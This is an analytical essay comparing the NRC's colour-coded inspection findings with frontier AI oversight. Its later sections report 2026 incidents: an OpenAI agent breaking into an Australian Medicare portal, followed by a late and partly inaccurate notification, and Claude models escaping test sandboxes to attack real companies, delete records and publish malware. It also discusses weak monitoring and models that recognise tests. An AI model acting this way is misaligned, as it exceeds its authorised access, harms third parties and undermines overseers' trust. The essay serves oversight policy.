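4. That respect cannot be ΔCDF, because a bad evacuation procedure or an excessive dose does not make core damage more frequent.

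So either equal colours have something else in common, or the NRC is counting together things that do not belong together.

### What the NRC adds up

The NRC used to combine colours across broader areas than it does now. Until May 2026, three White inputs in one "strategic performance area" moved a plant to Column 3. Reactor safety was one such area and included emergency preparedness, so two White pump findings and a White for a late emergency declaration had the same effect as one Yellow. Today a plant with those three Whites stays in Column 2.

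Yellow findings still add up across all seven cornerstones. Two Yellows put a plant in Column 4, and so does a single Red. A faulty emergency action level and an unguarded opening into a vital area can therefore together count for as much as a Red pump finding. A licensee in Column 4 is expected to meet the Commissioners, normally within six months, and to commission an outside assessment of its safety culture. It cannot leave the column until it has met the conditions in a formal letter.

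In 2004 the NRC began to assess security separately from the other cornerstones. The Commissioners agreed in 2011 to put security back into the Action Matrix, and the NRC updated its manual accordingly in 2012.

Timing can decide whether two Yellows count together. A finding counts from the first day of the quarter in which inspectors presented it to the licensee, even if the NRC decides the final colour months later. In one of the NRC's examples, a licensee resolves a Yellow finding in the middle of the first quarter. In March, inspectors present a different problem, which the NRC later rates Yellow. The NRC backdates the second finding to 1 January, so the two overlap and the plant goes to Column 4.

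Other rules keep some inputs out of the count. If one failure leads to both a finding and a poor performance indicator, staff recalculate the indicator without that failure and count the indicator only if it is still worse than Green. They also leave out "old design issues". These are past engineering errors that a licensee finds through a voluntary review and corrects, that routine checks would probably have missed, and that do not reflect its present programmes. A Yellow old design issue still gets its own supplemental inspection, but staff do not combine it with another Yellow.

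Even for equipment findings, the NRC does not really add up risk. Two Yellows at 2 × 10⁻⁵ each total 4 × 10⁻⁵, still in the Yellow range, but they move the plant to Column 4, as a single Red would. A plant with twenty Whites at 6 × 10⁻⁶ each stays in Column 2, even though they total 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, which is in the Red range.

### The vote on White findings

NRC staff argued that a White finding reflects a limited amount of risk, so each should bring its own proportionate response, as each Green does. They pointed out that no plant had reached Column 3 through accumulated Whites since 2015. *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-25-0045* says this record might show that the old rule was working, and argues that three Whites in one area suggest declining performance. *Commissioner Marzano's comments on SECY-25-0045* calls the change premature because the NRC was about to stop counting Whites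 that licensees had found themselves, and three of those still counted might be a good sign of trouble.

*Commissioner Nieh's comments on SECY-25-0045* (2025) supported the staff, stating that the process "was not designed to be a predictive program" and that resident inspectors could detect a decline. The Commission approved the change, evidently by three votes to two.

The two sides relied on different ideas of what a White is. If it is an amount of risk, small amounts add up, and the staff's reason for not adding them is poor. But three Whites may be informative if each is a sign of how well a licensee runs its plant, even when the possible harms are unrelated.

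The staff's own paper contains some evidence for treating findings as symptoms. It cites a review of plants where many findings shared a type of cause, such as poor human performance. These plants were at least twice as likely as others to leave Column 1, and nearly twice as likely to have an event that the NRC classed as an accident precursor within the next year. The Column 1 result is partly circular because colours determine the column, but the NRC identifies precursors through a separate risk analysis. The review covered shared causes rather than accumulated Whites, so it supports Crowell only indirectly.

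The NRC still counts findings that share a kind of cause, whatever their colour or cornerstone. It looks for 20 findings in a year that involve human performance, or 12 that involve how the licensee identifies and fixes problems. This count doesn't require a common scale of harm, because inspectors only have to recognise the same kind of cause in different places.

The comparability problem also became smaller when the NRC stopped adding White findings together. Placing a plant in Column 2 is now justified as long as each White deserves an inspection of its causes, and two findings can deserve that for unrelated reasons. The rule that two Yellows equal a Red depends more on comparability, because it assumes that Yellows from different cornerstones measure the same thing.

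### Margin, performance or response

One possible common meaning is loss of safety margin, which appears in the manual's verbal definitions of the colours. The chapter on colours defines a Yellow finding as a "significant reduction in safety margin". The chapter on the Action Matrix describes a plant with one Yellow finding as having only "moderate degradation in safety performance", and uses "significant" for Column 4. The chapters therefore differ on how large the decline is and on whether it is in safety margin or safety performance.

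The NRC's verbal labels do little to establish what a colour means, because the labels have changed while the ΔCDF thresholds have not. In 2025 the NRC's staff described White as "low to moderate" significance and Yellow as "substantial". Following a change in its enforcement policy, the NRC now calls them "low" and "moderate".

The areas also have no common unit for margin. An equipment finding can be rated White when the plant was still several failures away from core damage. A worker's dose is rated White only after it exceeds the legal limit, which leaves no margin by that measure. If the limit is itself cautious, as the NRC could argue, some margin remains, but its size depends on how cautiously each regulatory limit was set.

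Another possible shared meaning is a decline in the licensee's performance. This explains well which findings the NRC counts. A White finding moves the plant to Column 2 if an inspector found the problem but not if the licensee did, even though the public may be equally exposed in both cases. The exemption for old design issues follows the same logic. But performance does not explain the colours themselves, because the pump finding's colour depends on how long the pump was out of service.

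The remaining candidate is the response the NRC thinks fitting. The history of the process gives this some support. According to the NRC's technical basis, the founding paper, SECY-99-007A of March 1999, described how to rate reactor-safety deficiencies using thresholds consistent with those for performance indicators, so that the agency could use both in one assessment. ΔCDF made the colours equivalent within the reactor cornerstones that have risk models. The agency developed the methods for emergency preparedness, radiation and security later, partly through expert judgment, and considered them "acceptable starting points". The original common scale never covered all seven cornerstones, and the radiation panels filled the gap partly by considering what response each failure should bring.

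This avoids circular reasoning if the experts who set a threshold have an independent reason to want an inspection, such as doubt that licensees would find the cause on their own. Otherwise, the NRC would give two findings the same response because they share a colour, and the same colour because they get the same response. Setting thresholds this way is also consistent with the rule against choosing a colour to get a particular response, because experts can consider the response when they set a threshold for a whole class of findings, and inspectors can then apply the threshold without considering the response.

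If colours stand for responses, the NRC should revisit its thresholds whenever it changes a response. In 2026 it lightened its response to repeated White findings, which would be a reason to rate findings White more readily. But that same year it made findings in emergency preparedness and radiation protection less likely to be rated White.

### Two White findings compared

Suppose one plant has a pump finding with a ΔCDF of 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is rated White. Another plant's finding is also White, because a faulty emergency action level would lead staff to declare a General Emergency late in some accidents.

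They could be equal in expected harm to the public. Let the second plant have 3 × 10⁻⁵ core-damage accidents a year, the baseline in the earlier pump example, and let each of them call for a General Emergency. Let *p* be the share of these accidents in which the fault delays the declaration, and let *x* be the extra harm from the delay, as a fraction of the average harm from a core-damage accident. The two findings add the same expected harm per year if

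3 × 10⁻⁵ × *p* × *x* = 5 × 10⁻⁶, so *px* = 1/6

To be as serious as the pump finding, a fault that delays every declaration must make the average accident about 17% more harmful, which might be realistic for a fast release near a town. If the fault matters in only one accident out of ten, the delay must make those accidents 167% more harmful. Many action levels cover only a few kinds of accident, so the pump finding is probably the more serious of the two by this measure.

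The findings are more alike in how much safety margin remains. Each plant has lost one safeguard but still has another, since other pumps can cool the reactor and a second action level will eventually prompt the emergency declaration. But this likeness depends on the details of the example, because a pump finding could also be White if every pump had failed for a few hours.

An engineer's arithmetic error and a poor maintenance procedure may be equally careless. But the colour given to the arithmetic error depends on the plant's other action levels, which have nothing to do with how careful the engineer was.

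The easiest test to pass is whether the response fits the finding. In both cases, it is reasonable for the licensee to work out what went wrong and for inspectors to check the answer. But that response could also be reasonable for many Green findings, so passing this test does not show that the NRC applied the same threshold to both plants.

### Ceilings on the colours

Two methods are not fully comparable if only one can produce a Red. Under the 2026 methods, the highest possible colour depends on the kind of finding and often on whether an event such as an emergency, an overexposure or a disclosure has actually occurred.

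| Kind of finding | Highest colour if nothing has happened | Highest colour if something has |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor equipment | Red | Red |
| Risk-significant emergency function | Yellow | Red |
| Plans for extensive damage | Yellow | Red |
| Worker's radiation dose | Green | Red |
| Physical security (matrix) | Yellow | Yellow |
| Unsecured Safeguards Information | White | White |

One weakness in physical security therefore cannot put a plant in Column 4 through the matrix, however bad it is. Inspectors are also not allowed to combine several security deficiencies into a more serious one, and if a deficiency has several examples, they rate only the worst. A licensee with many moderate security problems would receive White findings, which are no longer added together.

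The security performance indicator has an even lower maximum of White, with no Yellow or Red band. The NRC explains that there is no risk basis for linking any level of this indicator to "mandatory plant shutdown", and that it expects the licensee's corrective actions and the NRC's own attention to interrupt a decline.

This explanation applies a stricter standard to Yellow and Red than the Action Matrix does, since a shutdown order is optional even in Column 4. The NRC also set the indicator's White threshold by professional judgment, despite having no risk basis for it.

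A better case for the ceilings is that Column 4 is a severe response to impose on judgment alone, and the NRC has other ways to deal with an extreme failure. It can order a shutdown whatever the colours are. It also allows Appendix M, which has no such ceiling, in rare cases where a licensee substantially fails to implement a strategy that can defend the plant. However, it is unclear how a case would reach Appendix M, because the matrix already has an entry for defenders who cannot prevent the loss of a complete target set. That entry leads to Yellow at most, and staff may not switch methods just because they think a colour is too low.

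The lack of a risk basis also weakens the case for the ceilings. If a weakness meant that any attack would cause core damage, its ΔCDF would be in the Red range once that plant was attacked more than once in 10,000 years. That rate is equivalent to about one attack a century across the 95 US reactors. Nobody knows whether the true rate is higher or lower, so the NRC has no more evidence for ruling out Red than for assigning it.

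### Whether an actual event should count

The methods also differ on whether harm that has already happened should raise the colour. Inspectors rate an emergency team's failure to notify the authorities during a General Emergency as Red, but if they discover when there is no emergency that the team could not have notified them, they rate the finding Yellow. In security, by contrast, inspectors now disregard whether a mislaid document was actually disclosed and whether a plant with faulty backups actually lost power.

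Analysts who use risk models do count some events. If a deficiency caused an upset such as a loss of cooling water to the steam generators, they set the frequency of that upset to 1.0, because it happened. They then calculate the chance that it would have led to core damage and subtract the normal chance. Suppose the upset normally happens once in ten years and leads to core damage twice in 100,000 times. The increase is

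(1.0 × 2 × 10⁻⁵) − (0.1 × 2 × 10⁻⁵) = 1.8 × 10⁻⁵

The finding is Yellow. If the same deficiency had doubled the frequency of the upset for a year without causing one, ΔCDF would have been 2 × 10⁻⁶ and the finding would have been White.

In cybersecurity, ratings depend even more on events when a weakness affects emergency functions. The NRC rates such a weakness Green unless an attack disabled a planning function during an exercise or a real emergency. It reasons that the licensee could otherwise correct the weakness before it did any harm. A licensee could also correct a broken notification process before it did harm, yet the NRC rates that Yellow as soon as an inspector discovers it. The NRC may treat the two differently because a cyber weakness disables nothing until someone attacks.

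The main argument against counting events, as with the two backup-power findings, is that licensees do not control them. A regulator that waits for harm also responds too late, and the NRC can deal with actual consequences through traditional enforcement.

However, ignoring an event can discard evidence of how bad a deficiency was. Suppose inspectors think a fault would disable an alarm system either once in ten years or once in a thousand years on average, and consider the two rates equally likely. If the system fails in the first year, the probability that the higher rate is correct rises from 50% to about 99%.

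This suggests counting an event when inspectors learn something new about the deficiency from it. They learn nothing about the licensee's neglected batteries when a storm cuts power from the grid, so the NRC was right to stop counting the power cut. In a real emergency, inspectors can see whether staff perform under pressure, which they cannot learn from reading procedures. But they can usually infer little about the team from the class of the emergency. The same failure to notify the county would be rated White in an Alert and Red in a General Emergency. That gap is reasonable if the colour represents danger to the public, but hard to defend if it represents the licensee's performance.

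## What frontier AI oversight would need to rate findings this way

To rate a broken notification process Yellow, an NRC inspector needs a written statement of what the process was meant to achieve, an assumed emergency to judge it against, and access to the procedures, equipment and staff. The Action Matrix then ties the colour to a particular response. As of December 2026, frontier AI oversight has some version of each of these, but AI developers wrote or volunteered much of it.

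### The rules developers work under

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Leading developers also have their own safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for and what they will do if a model proves dangerous.

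| Rules | Who checks | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code and AI Act | The European Commission's AI Office | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or withdrawal of a model |
| SB 53 | State authorities, largely from developers' own reports | Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| White House accord | An auditor the company hires, and a committee of its board | No legal penalty |
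| A developer's own framework | The company, sometimes with outside evaluators | Whatever the company has promised, plus SB 53 penalties where that law applies |

The AI Act's timetable gave the European Commission enforcement powers over these models from 2 August 2026. The American rules are less settled. The White House is considering giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. But Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discusses a leaked draft federal bill, written by Anthropic, that would override much state law.

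### A written list of functions

The EU Code comes closest to the NRC's planning standards. Its safety chapter commits developers to assess and reduce severe risks, protect their models from theft and report serious incidents. Developers must also define risk tiers for their models, including at least one that the model has not reached. But each developer defines its own tiers, so two companies can use the same word for different levels of danger.

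The accord has a similar gap, because an auditor hired in December may start work before there are any standards to audit against. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the six companies have accepted. By 31 December 2026, each is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.

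SB 53 is a firmer starting point because it requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. An inspector could treat a failure to follow the framework as the NRC treats a licensee's failure to meet its own standard. However, a developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, whereas an NRC licensee that relaxes its own procedures still has to meet the regulations.

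Developers do make such changes. Mowshowitz reports a complaint by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, that the third version of Anthropic's framework dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow or stop development if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. That may be a good reason, but an inspector cannot issue a finding against a company for breaking a commitment it has withdrawn.

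None of these rules ranks safeguards by how much depends on them, whereas the NRC puts notification above recovery planning, for example. A ranking for AI might start with detecting a model that acts outside its instructions, stopping it, preventing theft of its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and warning the authorities. Detection would count as a lost function if monitoring missed such behaviour entirely, and might count as degraded if monitoring caught it a day late.

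### An event to rate against

The EU Code names four kinds of severe risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by size, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. These definitions identify the harms an inspector should worry about, but they do not specify how skilled an attacker, or how capable and determined a misbehaving model, the inspector should assume. An inspector would need both assumptions to decide whether a safeguard had been lost.

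Anthropic has partly done this in its own analysis. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) into numbered claims. Some are about whether misalignment exists, and others are about whether the company would prevent the harm if it does. The report uses "likely to be mitigated" for catastrophic harm from misalignment that the company knows about or that appears only in certain contexts. For hidden misalignment that affects everything the model does, it says only that such harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

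NRC inspectors also assume an emergency first and then ask whether staff could have notified the county. But the design basis threat changes only when the NRC revises it. In AI oversight, the assumed adversary is a misaligned model as capable as the newest one the company has trained, so it grows stronger as the company trains more capable models, even if no one decides to revise the assumption.

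The rules also differ on whether harm must already have happened. Under the EU Code, the deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. Most of SB 53's "critical safety incidents" also require actual harm, but one requires only that a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. That resembles the NRC's old approach to a "substantial potential" for overexposure, and inspectors would have the same difficulty deciding how close a near miss has to be.

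### What an outside reviewer could conclude

The best evidence on access comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They called their review relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

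Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that the methods behind the rating would detect a higher risk.

The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After seeing them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone rating the monitoring from the public report alone could easily have rated the problem too low.

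METR had reached a similarly divided verdict in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from AI automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the rating but found that the company's evidence was not enough to establish it. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's agreement depended on evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

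An NRC inspector would have asked a different question. METR was judging how much risk existed, while the NRC rates how much a particular failing took away. Let *c* be the chance that a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, *t* the chance that it would try if it were, and *s* the chance that the safeguards would then fail. The overall risk is

*R* = *c* × *t* × *s*

With invented values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, *R* is 0.0005. If a new model raises *c* to 0.2 and nothing else changes, *R* rises twentyfold to 0.01. A reviewer who rates *R* might call the first case low and the second alarming. A reviewer who follows the NRC's emergency planning method would assume a capable model was already misbehaving and look only at *s*, which is poor in both cases. That reviewer would rate the weak safeguards as a serious finding while the risk was still low, and the developer would have time to fix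 them.

### Who gets in, and what they may publish

Access has since improved. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". It also said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive internal data but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders had to trust METR's judgment on the points that depended most on it.

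METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion paper, shows what such access can achieve. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed one of the company's early-warning thresholds. Whether a developer's models have crossed its own threshold is a narrow question that an inspector with enough data has a fair chance of settling.

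Secrecy does not rule out ratings, since the NRC rates security findings while keeping the details of the more serious ones private. But the NRC is a public agency, and it chooses each finding's colour and decides what to publish, whereas Anthropic makes the redactions even though it is the company under review.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not an adequate check because it lacks independence, staff and any authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges wrote before the new access began, but more access does not give METR authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The October review shows that METR will criticise Anthropic in public even when the company could veto the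 criticism, but not what METR would do if it might lose its access over a harsh review.

The accord will bring auditors to all six companies, but Stan notes that nothing fixes when they must finish their work.

### A response that follows from the rating

In August 2026 OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model after internal tests found significant progress in coding and cybersecurity. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that the model had crossed a "critical" threshold. This is the closest frontier AI has come to using an Action Matrix, because a rating led a developer to pause work. But OpenAI, not a regulator, set the threshold, ran the tests and chose what to pause.

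The threshold also measured what the model could do rather than any failing by the company. If OpenAI had left a monitoring system switched off for a month, whether the model had crossed the threshold would not have determined what happened next.

The European Commission can fine a developer or restrict a model, and California can seek penalties, but neither has published a scale that sets how much extra scrutiny each rating brings. AI oversight has little that corresponds to the NRC's supplemental inspections, which are milder than a fine. Under the accord, each company aims to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance. That committee could receive audit findings, but no rule requires the board to act on a bad one.

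### Rating before there is a risk model

Amodei has compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks, and Gyges assesses METR against the independence rules for accountants. Neither makes the comparison with the NRC's colours. The arguments below for and against that comparison draw on evidence from them and other writers, but are not positions those writers have taken.

The main argument for borrowing the NRC's methods is that they work without an agreed estimate of overall risk. The NRC ranks unguarded openings by the barriers behind them, even though it has no realistic estimate of how often attacks happen. An inspector of AI companies could likewise compare a monitor that covers none of a company's internal agents with one that covers most of them, without knowing how likely those agents are to misbehave.

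Published criteria also let outsiders find mistakes, such as the inconsistent cyber example in the NRC's security method. Anthropic's ratings are harder to check. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" between its first two risk reports. Without fixed criteria for those words, a reader cannot tell whether the danger grew or the company rated it more cautiously.

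Some of the groundwork exists. METR's progress report for June (2026) plots incidents on two scales: how far an AI agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended, and how deceptive it was. An oversight body could divide that chart into coloured regions, much as the NRC does with its matrix of exploitability and impact. It would have to add information about the developer, because both scales describe the model's conduct and do not show which safeguard failed or how long it had been broken. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, a single assessor also examined the same kind of risk at four competing companies.

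Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of verifying and auditing is premature, which gives reason to doubt that the field is ready. In Cotra's view, there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and developers' claims are too imprecise to confirm or refute. Cotra argues that the field first needs much more published evidence, in enough detail for rival companies to copy each other's safety work and for outside scientists to judge the evaluators.

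This objection is stronger against ratings of overall risk than against ratings of particular failings. An inspector can establish, without any theory of how AI systems come to seek power, that a company skipped a test it had promised to run. But Cotra's objection still applies when the inspector has to choose a colour. Rating the skipped test White and a gap in monitoring Yellow requires a shared view of which safeguard matters more, and there is little evidence for one. A rating system with public files could help to produce that evidence, since each file would describe a real safeguard and how it failed. It would help much less if developers could redact the files as freely as Anthropic redacted METR's assessment.

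### Thresholds that go out of date

Nuclear regulators have had decades to learn how reactors fail. The radiation methods use a legal dose limit as a fixed reference, emergency teams practise in regular exercises, and even the security method relies on engineers' knowledge of which equipment keeps the core cool. AI inspectors have no comparable knowledge of which safeguards would be decisive if lost.

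Many of the nuclear thresholds began as expert judgment, so they rest on less data than their age suggests. The NRC also replaced its first security method within a year. A regulator can therefore start with rough criteria and revise them, provided it has the authority to keep rating companies in the meantime.

Speed is a harder problem, because models could improve enough to make a rating invalid before it is final. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. If a rating stays valid until models have improved by as much as they used to in a year, it would last about 183 days at the faster pace. The NRC's goal for completing a serious rating is 255 days, so the final colour would arrive about ten weeks after it had stopped being valid. Revising a rating method can take even longer. The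 NRC's main revision of its emergency planning method took more than three years from the Commissioners' decision to its effective date.

An AI regulator could set shorter deadlines and issue provisional ratings. It could also keep the list of functions stable and revise only the examples, since a developer will need to detect and stop a misbehaving model however capable the model becomes. It could require a new rating of the main safeguards whenever a company starts using a markedly stronger model internally. However, faster ratings leave developers less time to produce evidence in their defence, and criteria that change every few months make it hard to tell whether a company is improving.

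It also assumes that inspectors can test the safeguards, and the comparison with nuclear exercises is least reassuring here. Guards in a mock attack know that it is an exercise, but if they stop the attackers, they have still shown that they can. A model that behaves well in a test may do so only because it recognises the test. METR (2026) raised this doubt in March about Anthropic's assessment of its Claude Opus 4.6 model, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published in December, treats awareness of being tested as one of the open problems with its own evaluations. Inspectors can partly avoid this problem by testing the monitoring system instead of the model, for instance by planting examples of known bad behaviour and counting how many it catches, but this only tests the system against behaviour someone has already thought of.

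## Two AI incidents rated by the nuclear methods

Two sets of events in 2026 have enough of a public record to try the nuclear methods on them. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government data portal, and the company did not tell the government until September. In four other cases, Claude models entered real outside systems while Anthropic was testing their hacking ability. The ratings below are only an illustration. No regulator has rated these incidents, and some of the judgments depend on facts the companies have not published.

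### The Medicare portal

In June OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model for internal use, without the full safeguards of its public products. One of the model's tasks was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. When it had difficulty finding the figures, it gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by Services Australia, where it ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote other files. This account comes from OpenAI's apology of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Gibson (2026) reproduces much of the apology in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records. The Australian government, in PM&C's *Terms of Reference* for a review of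 the incident, describes it as "mis-aligned activity during an internet research task".

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next. The dates are in Australian time.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The model enters the portal | 0 |
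| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of the breach | 92 |

### Was the notification function lost?

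The function here is assumed to be notifying the affected authorities in time for them to act. An NRC inspector would first look for the requirement or company standard that OpenAI had failed to meet.

OpenAI had a written procedure for contacting outsiders, its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which covers flaws that its staff and tools find in other people's software. A security engineer reviews each report before it goes out, and the company generally uses whatever channel the recipient prefers. The policy sets no deadline for private notice and does not mention break-ins by OpenAI's own models. The email of 10 September seems to have followed this procedure. It reported a "security vulnerability" to Services Australia's address for tips from the public, but the agency also needed to know that something had already exploited it.

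A strict inspector might therefore have no finding to issue, because OpenAI's policy set no deadline. The Australian government has since accepted a recommendation to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations set no reporting rule or start date.

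Taking the illustration further requires assuming a deadline. Forty-eight hours is reasonable because OpenAI gives its own suppliers that long to provide written notice of an actual or suspected security incident.

OpenAI took 29 days to inform agencies, counting from the date by which it certainly knew of the incident. It said it had wanted to give them a detailed account once its investigation was complete (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June*, 2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

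The NRC would count the delay from an earlier date if staff had missed a chance to notice the problem. If OpenAI should have been watching the run as it happened, the delay was 83 days, counted from 19 June. OpenAI missed a 48-hour limit whichever start date is used. The start date would matter under a longer limit, such as 60 days, which OpenAI met only if the delay is counted from 12 August.

On these assumptions, the function was lost and the finding is Yellow. The NRC gives Yellow to a plant whose process cannot alert any of the responsible agencies on time, and OpenAI had no process that would reliably have warned the agency within two days.

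The judgment most open to dispute is whether the function was lost, which makes the finding Yellow, or only degraded, which makes it White. The argument for Yellow is stronger, because for 29 days OpenAI knew of a way into a government server without the government knowing, and anyone else who found the flaw in that time could have used it. OpenAI could argue that it found the breach, wrote to the right agency and offered to brief its security staff, and that the agency confirmed the flaw within five days. If an inspector accepted this as reasonable assurance that OpenAI would notify victims, though late, the function would be degraded and the finding White.

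Inspectors would also rate the failure as a real event, which requires assigning it an emergency class, and keep whichever colour is higher. If the break-in counted as an Alert, the second lowest of the NRC's four classes, this rating would be White and would not change either result. It would decide the colour only if someone equated the incident with a Site Area Emergency or worse, which is hard to justify because OpenAI has found no sign that the model reached patients' records.

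The email's content matters as well as its date. OpenAI wrote on 10 September that it had found no evidence of the model accessing credentials, but its statement 18 days later listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An agency that believes its credentials are safe has less reason to replace them. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day, and the news took more than a week to reach national officials. OpenAI is responsible for choosing that inbox, but not for the slow handling after the email arrived.

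### The four Claude cases

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began checking its own tests two days later. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases that Anthropic found among 141,006 test runs. The search had missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic found a fourth case in August while gathering material for METR.

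In every case the model was doing a "capture-the-flag" exercise, in which it had to break into a target machine and retrieve a piece of secret information. The prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had left internet access open. The four cases consisted of seven runs, each lasting roughly 10 to 34 hours.

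| Model | What it did outside the test | Whether it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (January) | Broke into third parties' systems | Tried to abort its task but could not |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target; reached several hundred rows of production data and deleted records | No, although it recognised that the company was real |
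| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's systems | No |
| Internal research model | Broke into one company's application | Yes, once it concluded that the target was real |

Anthropic first described these events as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but withdrew that view in its September assessment. It now thinks that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, and that the models were reckless in pursuing their tasks. When researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged the possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

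### The security matrix applied to Claude

The NRC rates what the company did wrong rather than the event, so the finding is about the open connection. All four cases arose from exercises run by the same partner. When inspectors see several examples of one deficiency, they rate only the worst, so Anthropic would get one finding instead of four.

The open connection is better described as a programme failure than as human error. One engineer may have made the original mistake, but neither company noticed it for months. Anthropic says that checking every internet path beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have exposed the problem sooner. The earliest known case was in January and Anthropic halted its cyber tests on 23 July, so the gap lasted about six months, which is Level II on the NRC's exploitability scale.

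The next criterion is who could have noticed the weakness. Staff at both companies could have found the connection in the logs, and the models found it from inside the test. Outsiders apparently could not see it, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected the break-ins. A weakness that someone can discover only with access to the site is also Level II.

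Two Level II ratings average to Level II. If an uncontrolled and undetected exit is as serious as the uncontrolled and undetected entry in the NRC's example, the impact is high and the finding is White.

Now suppose an inspector disputes the duration. Anthropic has not published the date on which the misconfiguration began. It started running cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025, 17 months before it halted them, so the gap could have been more than a year old. The NRC's inspectors assume more than a year when they cannot establish the length of a programme failure. Duration then rises to Level III, and the average becomes

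(3 + 2) / 2 = 2.5

which rounds up to Level III. With a high impact, the finding is Yellow. If an inspector also insisted on treating the four cases as separate deficiencies, Anthropic would have four Yellows, enough to put a nuclear plant in Column 4 of the Action Matrix instead of Column 3.

The NRC's method for unguarded openings gives Yellow in fewer steps. It counts the barriers left behind an opening, and here there may have been none. Anthropic had switched off its usual cyber safeguards to measure what the models could do, which left isolation from the internet as the main protection for everyone else. Two NRC methods can give different colours on the same facts, so an auditor would have to choose between them before knowing the results.

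### Terms that do not carry over

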